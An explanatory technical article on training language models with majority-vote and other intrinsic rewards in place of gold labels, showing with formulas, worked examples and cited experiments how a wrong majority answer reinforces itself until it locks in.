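# Training language models without labels, and how agreement on wrong answers reinforces itself

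## How a model is trained on its own majority answers

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. It may therefore give different arguments and different answers when asked the same question twice. Label-free training uses this variation. In its most common form, a training program asks the model one question many times, treats the most frequent answer as correct, and adjusts the model's parameters so that this answer comes up more often. The program does not check the answer against a person's judgment or an answer key.

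The method can substantially raise accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. It can also reinforce a mistake, because the most frequent answer is sometimes wrong and the method cannot detect when it is. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from mathematics problems with short final answers and from open models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading commercial systems.

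### What a gold label does

Label-free training modifies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the technique behind reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. In reinforcement learning, a model produces output, the output receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded output more likely. The reward is "verifiable" when a mechanical check computes it. For a mathematics problem, the check needs a gold label, the reference answer known to be correct. A program extracts the final answer from each sample (one complete response drawn from the model, often called a "rollout"), compares it with the gold label, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

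Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, write the aim of this kind of training as maximising the average reward, or pass rate:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ is the distribution from which the model draws its responses, $y$ is one response and $r(y)$ is its reward. The gold label is used only to compute $r$, so label-free methods compute a different $r$ without it and keep the rest of the training procedure.

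One reason to want another $r$ is the effort of checking answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, point out that gold labels in mathematics take expert work, and that checking code takes thorough test suites and an environment to run them in. A more ambitious reason is to train models on questions that people cannot answer. Shafayat and colleagues argue that superhuman performance will require training in settings where humans may not know the solution, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, expect reliable answers to become harder to get as models match or pass human experts in specialised fields.

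The experiments are much more relevant to the first reason than to the second. They use competition problems and exercises with known answers, which are withheld from the reward but used to measure accuracy. A vote among samples may be a worse guide on questions at the edge of human knowledge, and experiments of this design cannot show whether it is.

Labels are also missing by definition in test-time training, where a model adapts to the unlabelled questions on which it will then be tested. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built their method, *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), for this setting.

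### One training step

TTRL and the Self-Rewarded Training of Shafayat and colleagues appeared concurrently and share the same loop:

1. Take a question and draw $n$ samples from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each sample.
3. Count the answers and make the most frequent one the pseudo-label, an answer that the procedure treats as correct although nobody has checked it.
4. Give each sample a reward of 1 if its answer equals the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
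5. Convert the rewards into advantages, which measure how each sample did relative to the others for the same question.
6. Change the parameters so that samples with a positive advantage become more likely and samples with a negative one less likely. Then start again with the changed model.

Steps 3 and 4 are the only new ones. Written out, the majority-vote reward for sample $y_i$ is

$$r(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y_i) = \hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_j) = a]$$

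where $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer in $y$ and $\hat{a}$ is the pseudo-label. "Majority" is a loose word for this. As Zhao and colleagues note, the rule is really one of plurality: an answer with three votes out of eight wins if no other answer has more. The literature says "majority vote" all the same.

The idea that the most popular answer is a good guess goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which used voting to answer questions, without any training. The researchers hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones reach different answers. With PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a vote over 40 samples solved 74.4% of the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 56.5% for a single response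 built from the most probable token at each step. Voting helps across many questions, but not on a question where one mistake is so natural that most samples make it.

Step 5 needs more explanation. A reward of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy question every sample may earn it. Both methods therefore compare each sample with its siblings. Zuo and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which defines the advantage as

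$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Older algorithms trained a second network to predict how much reward a question should yield. GRPO uses the group's average instead. Every token in sample $i$ receives the same $A_i$, so training reinforces any muddled reasoning in a sample that reaches the pseudo-label and suppresses any sound steps in one that misses it.

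In the simplest version of step 6, the parameters move along the sum of $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over the samples. The gradient in that expression points in the direction that makes $y_i$ more probable; the advantage sets how far to go and whether to go forwards or backwards. GRPO adds two brakes:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}[\,\bar g\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad g_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

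Here $\bar g$ is the average of $g_{i,t}$, first over the tokens in each sample and then over the $n$ samples. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the probability of token $t$ under the updated model with its probability under the model that drew the sample. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in response to a single batch. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In label-free training, this penalty is the only term in the objective that does not depend on the vote, so only it can counteract a wrong pseudo-label. But it is often weak or absent. Shafayat and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations omit the penalty.

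If all the rewards in a group are equal, the numerator of the advantage formula is zero for every sample, and the model learns nothing from the question. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) With gold labels, this happens whenever every sample is wrong, which *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) calls the zero-reward barrier. Under voting, the rewards cannot all be zero, because at least one sample always matches the pseudo-label. A question far beyond the model's ability can therefore still produce an update. If all the answers differ, the choice of pseudo-label is arbitrary, and the pseudo-code in TTRL takes whichever answer the counter lists first.

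The two methods differ in details that matter little for what follows. Zuo and colleagues train on one benchmark at a time, drawing 64 samples per question to choose the pseudo-label and training on 32 of them. Shafayat and colleagues train mostly on problem sets separate from the test questions. They draw 32 samples for each of 16 questions and use all of them for both voting and training, except that they exclude samples without a readable answer from the vote and discard a question if no sample has one. They update the model with RLOO instead of GRPO. RLOO is a related method that subtracts the average reward of the other samples and does not divide by the standard deviation. Voting adds almost no computation, since reinforcement learning with gold labels already draws a group of samples per question. Both groups report accuracy close to that of training on gold labels, but with Self-Rewarded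 Training this lasts only until long runs collapse.

### An example with eight samples

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 36. Of the model's eight sampled answers, three are 42, two are 36, and the other three each appear once. The pseudo-label is 42, so the rewards are three 1s and five 0s. Their mean is $3/8 = 0.375$ and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each answer of 42 gets $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx +1.29$. Every other answer gets $(0 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx -0.77$.

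| Answer | Samples | Reward from the vote | Advantage | Reward from the gold label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (wrong) | 3 | 1 | +1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 36 (correct) | 2 | 0 | −0.77 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Three other answers (wrong) | 1 each | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |

These figures use a standard deviation that divides by the number of samples, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by one less gives +1.21 and −0.72, and RLOO would give +0.71 and −0.43. The signs are the same in all three versions.

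Compared with training on the gold label, training on the wrong majority answer reverses the direction of the update for five of the eight samples. The two correct samples get the same low reward as the three stray ones. The reward is binary and depends only on whether a sample matches the majority answer, so it doesn't reflect that 36 came second by just one vote.

A sample's advantage depends on the winning answer's vote share, the fraction of samples that give that answer. If this share is $p$, samples with the winning answer get an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and all the others get $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Suppose seven of the eight samples had said 42 and one had said 36. The seven would each get +0.38, and the other would get −2.65. This happens because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, which is small when a group nearly agrees. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human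 Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect for gold labels, where it inflates the advantages on questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved. A lone sample with such a large negative advantage is wrong if the labels are gold, but it may be the only correct one if the label comes from a vote.

### Measuring accuracy

Three measures recur in this literature, and the example gives a different value for each.

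Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sample. To reduce noise, researchers average it over several samples. Zuo and colleagues usually draw 16 responses per question and report the fraction that are correct. In the example, pass@1 is 2/8, or 25%. Maj@k is the accuracy of the majority answer among $k$ samples. For one question it is either 0 or 1, and here maj@8 is 0 because the majority answer is wrong. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Here pass@8 is 1 because the eight samples include a correct one, and pass@2, for two samples picked at random from the eight, is 13/28, or about 46%.

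Pass@k shows whether the model can still produce the right answer, and maj@k shows whether that answer wins the vote. One can change without the other. *DeepSeekMath* compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that training improved maj@k but left pass@k unchanged. The paper interprets this to mean that training made correct responses the model could already produce more likely, and did not give it new abilities. That run used a trained reward model and no voting, so the pattern is not unique to label-free training. But rewarding agreement directly encourages it, because if all of a model's samples gave the same answer to each question, pass@1, maj@k and pass@k would be equal.

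### Other rewards from the model's own outputs

A majority vote is one kind of intrinsic reward, which is a reward computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. He et al. divide intrinsic rewards into two groups. Ensemble-based rewards, which include the majority vote, compare several samples with one another. Certainty-based rewards measure how confident the model was while producing a single sample. In the table, $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, $T$ is the length of the sample, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

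| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Little spread in the choice of each next token |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p_t)$ | Next-token distributions far from uniform |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Probable tokens, and few of them |
| Semantic clusters | Size of the sample's cluster, divided by $n$ | Many other samples that mean the same |

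Entropy and self-certainty are close in practice, but they weight tokens differently. Entropy weights each token by the probability the model gives it, so implausible tokens hardly count. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally and rises when the model makes implausible tokens even less likely. Zhao and colleagues prefer self-certainty because earlier work had found it less biased towards long responses. Their method, Intuitor, replaces the 0 or 1 reward in the GRPO advantage with the self-certainty score and changes nothing else.

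They also compared the three kinds of reward on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter open model, using 7,500 training problems from MATH and seven samples per problem. On a test set of 500 problems, the untrained model scored 54.4%. Training on gold labels and training on the plurality vote each raised the score to 63.6%, and training on self-certainty raised it to 61.2%. With 500 problems and one small model, a gap of 2.4 points is too small to rank the methods. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that the exact form of the reward matters less than one might expect. He and colleagues go further and argue that all intrinsic rewards end up moving probability onto answers the model already prefers, right or wrong, an effect they call sharpening.

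The fourth row of the table is EMPO, which, as He and colleagues describe it, groups samples by meaning and rewards each with the relative size of its group. In the eight-sample example, each 42 would get 3/8, each 36 2/8 and each stray 1/8. After normalisation, the advantages are +1.15, 0 and −1.15. The wrong answer, 42, still gains, but this one update leaves the correct 36s alone, whereas the ordinary vote would push them down.

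Unlike voting, certainty-based rewards do not require a final answer that can be extracted and compared. He and colleagues note that many general tasks offer no criterion for deciding when two responses agree, so voting is mostly limited to areas like mathematics. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether maximising average self-certainty gives lasting gains, and proposes a binary reward that compares the certainty profiles of sampled responses to the same question.

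People still supply the questions in all of these methods, but in R-Zero a model generates those too. One copy of the model, the challenger, writes problems, and another, the solver, trains on them with the majority-vote reward. According to He and colleagues, the challenger's reward is highest when the solver's confidence is near 50%, and the challenger is penalized for repeating itself. This is meant to produce varied problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. R-Zero also keeps a problem only if its solve rate falls inside a preset band, which requires a round of solver samples for every candidate. Without gold labels, "solve rate" can mean only the rate of agreement with the vote, so the challenger is rewarded for finding problems on which the solver is divided. If the relation between agreement and accuracy that researchers have measured on existing problem sets carries over, the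 majority answer is least likely to be right on these problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) classes R-Zero as "ungrounded" self-play because it has no outside check. It contrasts R-Zero with *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a model also sets its own tasks, but the tasks are programming exercises and running the code shows whether a solution is correct.

### Earlier self-training

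Before large language models existed, image-classification researchers with few labelled pictures were already training networks on pseudo-labels, which are labels the network itself assigns to unlabelled pictures. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) examined confirmation bias, in which training on an incorrect prediction raises the network's confidence in it and makes the network harder to correct later. The paper tested two remedies on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The first, mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels to make the network's predictions less confident. With 4,000 labelled images, it cut the error rate from 11.4% to 7.2%. With 500 it was not enough, and the error stayed at 32.1%. A batch of 100 images then contained only one gold label on average, so the second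 remedy was to guarantee a minimum number in every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise found that confirmation bias grows more severe as labels become scarcer. Label-free training of language models is the extreme case, with no gold labels at all, so it cannot use the second remedy.

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models by combining it with the majority vote of Wang and colleagues. They drew 32 reasoning paths per question from PaLM-540B, kept every path that ended at the most frequent answer, and fine-tuned the model to imitate those paths. Accuracy on GSM8K, measured by voting both before and after, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. They did not remove wrong majorities, and justified this by showing that, on the GSM8K training questions, answers reached by a larger share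 of paths were more often correct. Wrong majority answers therefore tended to have few paths and contributed little to the training data. That protection depended on the procedure as well as on the model. All the votes came from the original model, in a single round, and fine-tuning copied the winning paths without directly penalising the others. TTRL and Self-Rewarded Training hold a new vote at every step, using samples from a model that earlier votes have already changed, and they make the losing answers less likely.

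## Why a wrong majority answer strengthens itself

When a vote picks a wrong answer as the pseudo-label, the update makes the model more likely to produce that answer, and the next vote samples from the updated model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop in which the pseudo-label becomes "even more confidently wrong". Whether more samples can break the loop depends on why the vote was wrong.

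### Two kinds of voting error

A model has some probability of giving each possible answer to a question, and a vote over 8 or 64 samples only estimates these probabilities. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish population-majority bias, where the model's most probable answer is wrong, from finite-rollout variation, where the vote picks a different answer from the most probable one by chance.

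Their analysis takes a question with only two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single sample is correct. Let $B$ equal 1 if the most probable answer is wrong (that is, if $\rho < 1/2$) and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability that a vote over $m$ samples misses the most probable answer. The probability $U$ that the pseudo-label is wrong is then

$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V)$$

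If the most probable answer is right, the label is wrong only when the vote misses that answer. If the most probable answer is wrong, the label is wrong unless the vote misses it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, bounds the chance of a miss:

$$V \le \exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

So $V$ shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows, while $B$ does not depend on $m$. The table applies the bound to two questions, one on each side of an even split.

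| Samples in the vote | Correct answer at 60%: label wrong with probability at most | Correct answer at 40%: label wrong with probability at least |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

These are guaranteed bounds, and they are loose. For the question the model answers correctly 40% of the time, a normal approximation puts the actual probability of a wrong label at about 0.95 with 64 samples, compared with 0.60 for a single sample. On such a question, the majority vote becomes less reliable as the number of samples grows.

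Across a whole set of questions, the share of wrong labels settles, as $m$ grows, at the fraction of questions whose most probable answer is wrong, provided that no question is split exactly evenly. Wang and colleagues derive this for training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but the result concerns only the labels, so it holds for TTRL too. When they compared votes of 16, 32 and 64 samples on 83 problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, the larger votes gave steadier labels, as the theory predicts. However, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that if most of the questions used to choose the size of a vote have a correct most probable answer, larger votes can look better overall because the average hides the questions on which they do harm.

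Most mathematics problems have more than two possible answers, so the 50% threshold doesn't apply to them. As *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes, a correct answer that appears only 20% of the time can still win if the other 80% of samples disagree with one another. The vote's reliability depends on the gap $\gamma$ between the probabilities of the most probable answer and the second most probable. If a model can give $A$ different answers, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that a vote over $m$ samples finds the most probable one with probability at least $1-(A-1)e^{-m\gamma^2/2}$. The number of samples needed for a reliable vote grows as $1/\gamma^2$, according to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), so halving the gap quadruples the number required.

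Suppose that, in the earlier problem whose correct answer is 36, the model that produced the eight samples has a 0.40 probability of giving the wrong answer 42, a 0.30 probability of giving 36, and a 0.30 probability of giving some other answer. If a tie counts as half a win, 36 gets more votes than 42 about 37% of the time with 8 samples, 17% with 64 and 3% with 256. The correct answer is rewarded on this question only when sampling error puts it ahead, which happens less often as the number of samples grows.

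### How one vote tilts the next

He and colleagues work out how far training can move the model after a single vote. They start from the expected reward minus the penalty for drifting from a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the majority-vote reward. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer under the reference model and $q$ its probability under the new one. Among responses that reach the majority answer, the best new model leaves the relative proportions alone, because changing them would add to the penalty without adding reward. The same goes for all the other responses. The only choice left is $q$, which should maximise

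$$q - \beta\left[q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The left side is the odds of the majority answer, its probability divided by the probability of all other answers. One full round of optimisation multiplies these odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not the majority answer is correct. He et al. derive the same formula from a known general solution of the objective, then repeat the step with the tilted model as the new reference.

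With $\beta = 1$, each full step multiplies the odds by about 2.72. If 42 wins every vote, the running example goes as follows.

| Full steps taken | 42 (wrong) | 36 (correct) | All other answers | Chance of at least one 36 in eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 25% |

At the start, the wrong answer, 42, leads the correct answer, 36, by four to three. After three steps it leads by about 27 to one, and three quarters of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer. The model is approaching lock-in, the state in which a wrong majority is so dominant that the model hardly ever samples the correct answer. At that point, even training with gold labels would have few correct samples to reinforce.

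A real update moves the model only part of a full step, because a full step means optimising against one vote until there is nothing more to gain, whereas training normally makes one gradient update and votes again. If an update covered a tenth of the distance, the first would raise the probability of the answer 42 from 0.40 to only 0.42. Setting $\beta = 1$, on the other hand, understates the size of a full step. At the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, a full step would multiply the answer's odds by about 70 billion. In practice, therefore, the size and number of the updates determine how fast the probability rises, and $\beta$ hardly matters.

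He and colleagues also tested whether training can reach the optimum for a fixed vote. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 questions, took the majority answers, and used those same answers for all 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward rose to 1.0, while accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. The predicted reward is close to 1.0 for any small $\beta$, so the run supports the predicted end point but cannot confirm the exact factor.

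Partial steps also differ from full ones in a way that hurts a correct runner-up. In the table, 36 and the stray answers shrink by the same proportion. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, write out a single gradient update for a simplified model that has one adjustable score, or logit, per answer. In that model, a losing answer's score falls in proportion to its number of votes. In the original group of eight, 36 had two votes and each stray answer had one, so the score of 36 drops twice as far. The update therefore lowers the score of the majority answer's strongest rival the most, and when the majority is wrong, that rival may well be the correct answer.

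### Testing the sharpening theorem

He and colleagues state a theorem about repeating this step. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every round. They conclude that this probability converges to 1 geometrically, meaning that the probability left for all other answers shrinks by a constant factor, $e^{-1/\beta}$, each round.

The stated rate does not follow from the stated assumptions. For example, a probability can rise every round without ever passing 0.50 if it goes 0.40, 0.45, 0.475 and so on, halving its distance to 0.50 each time. The proof in the paper's appendix uses the stronger assumption that each update covers at least some fixed fraction, $\eta_{\min}$, of the distance to the full-step optimum. Convergence to 1 does follow under that assumption.

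One inequality in the proof nevertheless points the wrong way. It implies that the leftover probability shrinks at least as fast in the early rounds as it does near the end, and the reverse is true. In the running example, the leftover goes from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17 and 0.07, which means factors of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41 that only gradually approach $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The repair is simple. The majority's probability never falls, so the slowest guaranteed shrinkage is the one at the start, and the leftover shrinks per round by a factor of at most

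$$1 - \eta_{\min}\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_0}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_0}, \qquad \alpha = e^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the majority's initial probability. Geometric convergence survives, but at a rate that depends on the step size and the starting point. The rate $e^{-1/\beta}$ applies only to full steps, and only near the limit. With updates that cover a tenth of the distance and $\beta = 1$, the leftover near the limit would shrink by about 6% per update instead of 63%.

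The repaired version is still somewhat idealised. When the majority answer has reached a probability of 0.99, about 92% of eight-sample groups are unanimous and produce no update, so updates probably do not all cover a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. This hardly matters in practice, because an answer at 0.99 has already locked in.

A more consequential idealisation is that the theorem uses the latest model as the reference in every round. If the reference stays fixed at the starting model and 42 keeps winning the vote, the optimum stays where it was after the first full step. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of 42 would stop rising at 0.64. A strong enough penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could therefore limit a wrong majority, though it would limit a right one equally. At $\beta = 0.04$, the probability would stop so close to 1 that the penalty offers no real protection.

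The remaining assumption is that the majority answer never changes. He et al. justify it by the law of large numbers: a large enough vote picks the most probable answer, which training then makes more probable still. When they checked this on four problems, the majority answer stayed the same and its share passed 98% within 50 steps. But they drew 1,024 samples per step, so chance had almost no effect on the vote. With groups of eight, which they also consider reasonably stable, 36 would beat 42 in more than a third of the first votes in the running example. Each of those votes would make 36 more probable and 42 less probable. A few of them in a row could reverse the lead, after which the loop would reinforce the correct answer, 36.

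Hwang and colleagues calculate how often this happens. In their simplified model, the most probable answer gains on every rival on average, but a short run of lucky votes can overturn a narrow lead. The runner-up's chance of winning in the end is approximately

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the two leaders' logits, $\eta$ is the effective step size, $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Small steps average over many votes before anything is settled, which favours the initial leader. Large steps let a few early votes decide. In a simulated question with ten options, two close leaders and groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the runs, and the lead had usually changed hands for the last time long before either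 answer became dominant.

In actual networks, however, all answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of a minor answer can also lower that of one of the two leaders. The answer with a narrow initial lead may then be the one more likely to lose. Hwang and colleagues tested their predictions on three language models answering multiple-choice questions with a single token. Among the questions they continued training on for 300 steps, 1,792 had an answer that had locked in by reaching a probability of 95%, and none of these answers was ever overtaken. These tests don't establish whether the same law describes long chains of reasoning that end in a free-form number.

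The theorem's assumption holds if the noise is removed. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) follow the average update on a single question and find that, from almost every starting point, the initially most probable answer ends up on top unless something keeps the answers spread out. They also prove that a term which encourages variety but treats all answers alike preserves their order. If 42 starts ahead of 36, such a term can keep 36 among the samples but cannot move it into the lead. With noise, the assumption is therefore reasonable for questions with a clear leader but poor for near ties.

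All of these results consider each question separately. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) criticizes this approach because an actual update combines many questions, and the errors on them need not point in the same direction.

### The extra weight of weak majorities

In GRPO, a sample that gives the majority answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, where $f$ is that answer's vote share, so the advantage grows as the majority gets weaker. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) see this as a danger in *What If Consensus Lies?*, because the model's answers vary more on hard questions, which makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong. A few samples that happen to share a mistake can then have a disproportionate effect on the update. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* also reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty.

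The size of the effect depends on whether one measures it per sample or in total. A weak majority gives each winning sample a large advantage, but there are few of them. In the simplified model of Hwang and colleagues, the combined push on the winning answer's logit is the advantage multiplied by the vote share $f$, which equals $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. If the advantage were not divided by the standard deviation, the combined push would be $f(1-f)$.

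| Vote share of the winner | Advantage of each winning sample | Combined push on the winning answer | Combined push without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.36 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The combined push is greatest at a vote share of one half, with or without the division, but the division increases the relative weight of the extremes. With it, a winner with 5% of the votes gets about 44% of the push it would get with half the votes, compared with 19% without it. Yan and colleagues are right that group normalisation amplifies weak majorities, but the effect on the answer as a whole is much milder than one would expect from the advantage of 4.36.

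Normalisation boosts the nearly unanimous votes in the bottom row by the same proportion as the votes in the top row, so the push fades more slowly as an answer takes over. A wrong majority therefore grows faster both when it is barely ahead and when it is close to locking in. RLOO skips the division and so lacks both effects, but it still rewards the wrong answer.

### Why the samples cannot expose a wrong majority

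Wrong majorities are hard to detect and leave out when the vote is decisive, because the votes aren't scattered, which would have been a warning sign. Wang and colleagues call this kind of error "generally unidentifiable" without outside supervision.

Suppose a model answers 42 with probability 0.9 and 36 with probability 0.1 on each of two questions, and its responses look alike in every other respect. The correct answer is 42 to the first question and 36 to the second. Any test that uses only the model's samples must accept 42 equally often on both questions. If it reliably accepts the correct majority answer on the first, it also reliably accepts the wrong one on the second. Drawing a thousand more samples would give a more precise estimate of the 0.9 but would not help tell the questions apart.

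Statistical guarantees for voting have the same limit. *CITE* (2026) offers a procedure that decides when to stop sampling and certifies, with a chosen error rate, that a particular answer is the model's most probable one. The paper states explicitly that this does not certify the answer as correct. Wang and colleagues similarly treat the vote share only as a sign of whether another vote would give the same label. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, therefore aims to reduce only the harm done by sampling variation.

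In one of their runs, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on the problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The average share of votes for the leading answer climbed towards 1 throughout training, which would have looked like steady progress without an answer key, but the accuracy of the pseudo-labels stayed near zero.

The word "generally" in the claim allows for exceptions. The two imaginary questions are indistinguishable because their responses were assumed to be alike in every respect, and real responses contain more than a final answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability a model gave each candidate answer at successive points in its reasoning. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, these probabilities tended to favour a response's final answer early and consistently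 when that answer was correct, and to fluctuate for longer when it was incorrect. If that pattern holds for a given question, the reasoning contains information that a majority vote ignores. But the pattern is a tendency found by checking responses against known answers, and a model with a firm misconception may favour the wrong answer throughout its reasoning. The comparison also requires at least two different answers among the samples, so it cannot be made once a wrong majority has become unanimous.

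## What happens to individual problems during training

A benchmark average alone cannot reveal lock-in, because gains on some problems offset losses on others. Three groups of researchers have therefore tracked individual problems through training. All three find that training mostly reinforces the answers the model already favors, but they differ widely on how many correct answers the model loses.

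### Training on one problem at a time

Training on a single problem matches the theory most closely, because updates for other problems cannot interfere. He et al. drew 25 problems at random from MATH-500, a 500-problem test set taken from MATH, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 passes with eight samples per pass. The reward was the average log-probability of a sample's own tokens rather than a vote, so the samples most probable under the model earned the most. Throughout training, they checked the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always takes the most probable next token.

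The greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only 3 of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start.

The highest-reward samples plausibly explain the exceptions. On the two problems that training fixed, the highest-reward sample was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong, so the reward pulled the model towards the correct answer. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward sample kept alternating between correct and incorrect answers.

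A rate of 3 in 25 problems is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 31%. A majority vote might also behave differently, since an answer can win through many samples that are each improbable. But the majority answer never changed on the four problems that He and colleagues trained with the vote itself. The experiment also covers only the problem being trained on, and the same updates can correct wrong answers to other problems.

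### A benchmark locked into wrong answers

In Wang and colleagues' AIME 2025 run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, agreement among the model's answers approached 1 on mostly wrong pseudo-labels, and accuracy on the benchmark finally fell to zero. The drop in accuracy was small, because the untrained model scored only 0.8%, or about 8 correct responses out of 960 (32 samples for each of 30 problems). The rise in agreement is more informative, because it shows that a model that hardly ever finds the right answer can still converge on a wrong one. All four training methods in the comparison, including the researchers' own, collapsed with this model on this benchmark.

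The same hardening can raise accuracy when the model starts from a better position. Wang and colleagues also ran TTRL on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with five models. Four of the resulting scores are whole multiples of one thirtieth:

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after TTRL | Equivalent number of problems after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2.9% | 3.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 7.4% | 13.3% | 4 of 30 |
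| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 6.9% | 16.7% | 5 of 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.2% | 20.0% | 6 of 30 |

Each score averages 32 samples per problem, so it could easily have landed between these values, as all four scores did before training. The simplest explanation is that after training, each model got every problem either right in all 32 samples or wrong in all 32. If so, the 7-billion-parameter model gained almost 8 points while settling on wrong answers to 24 problems.

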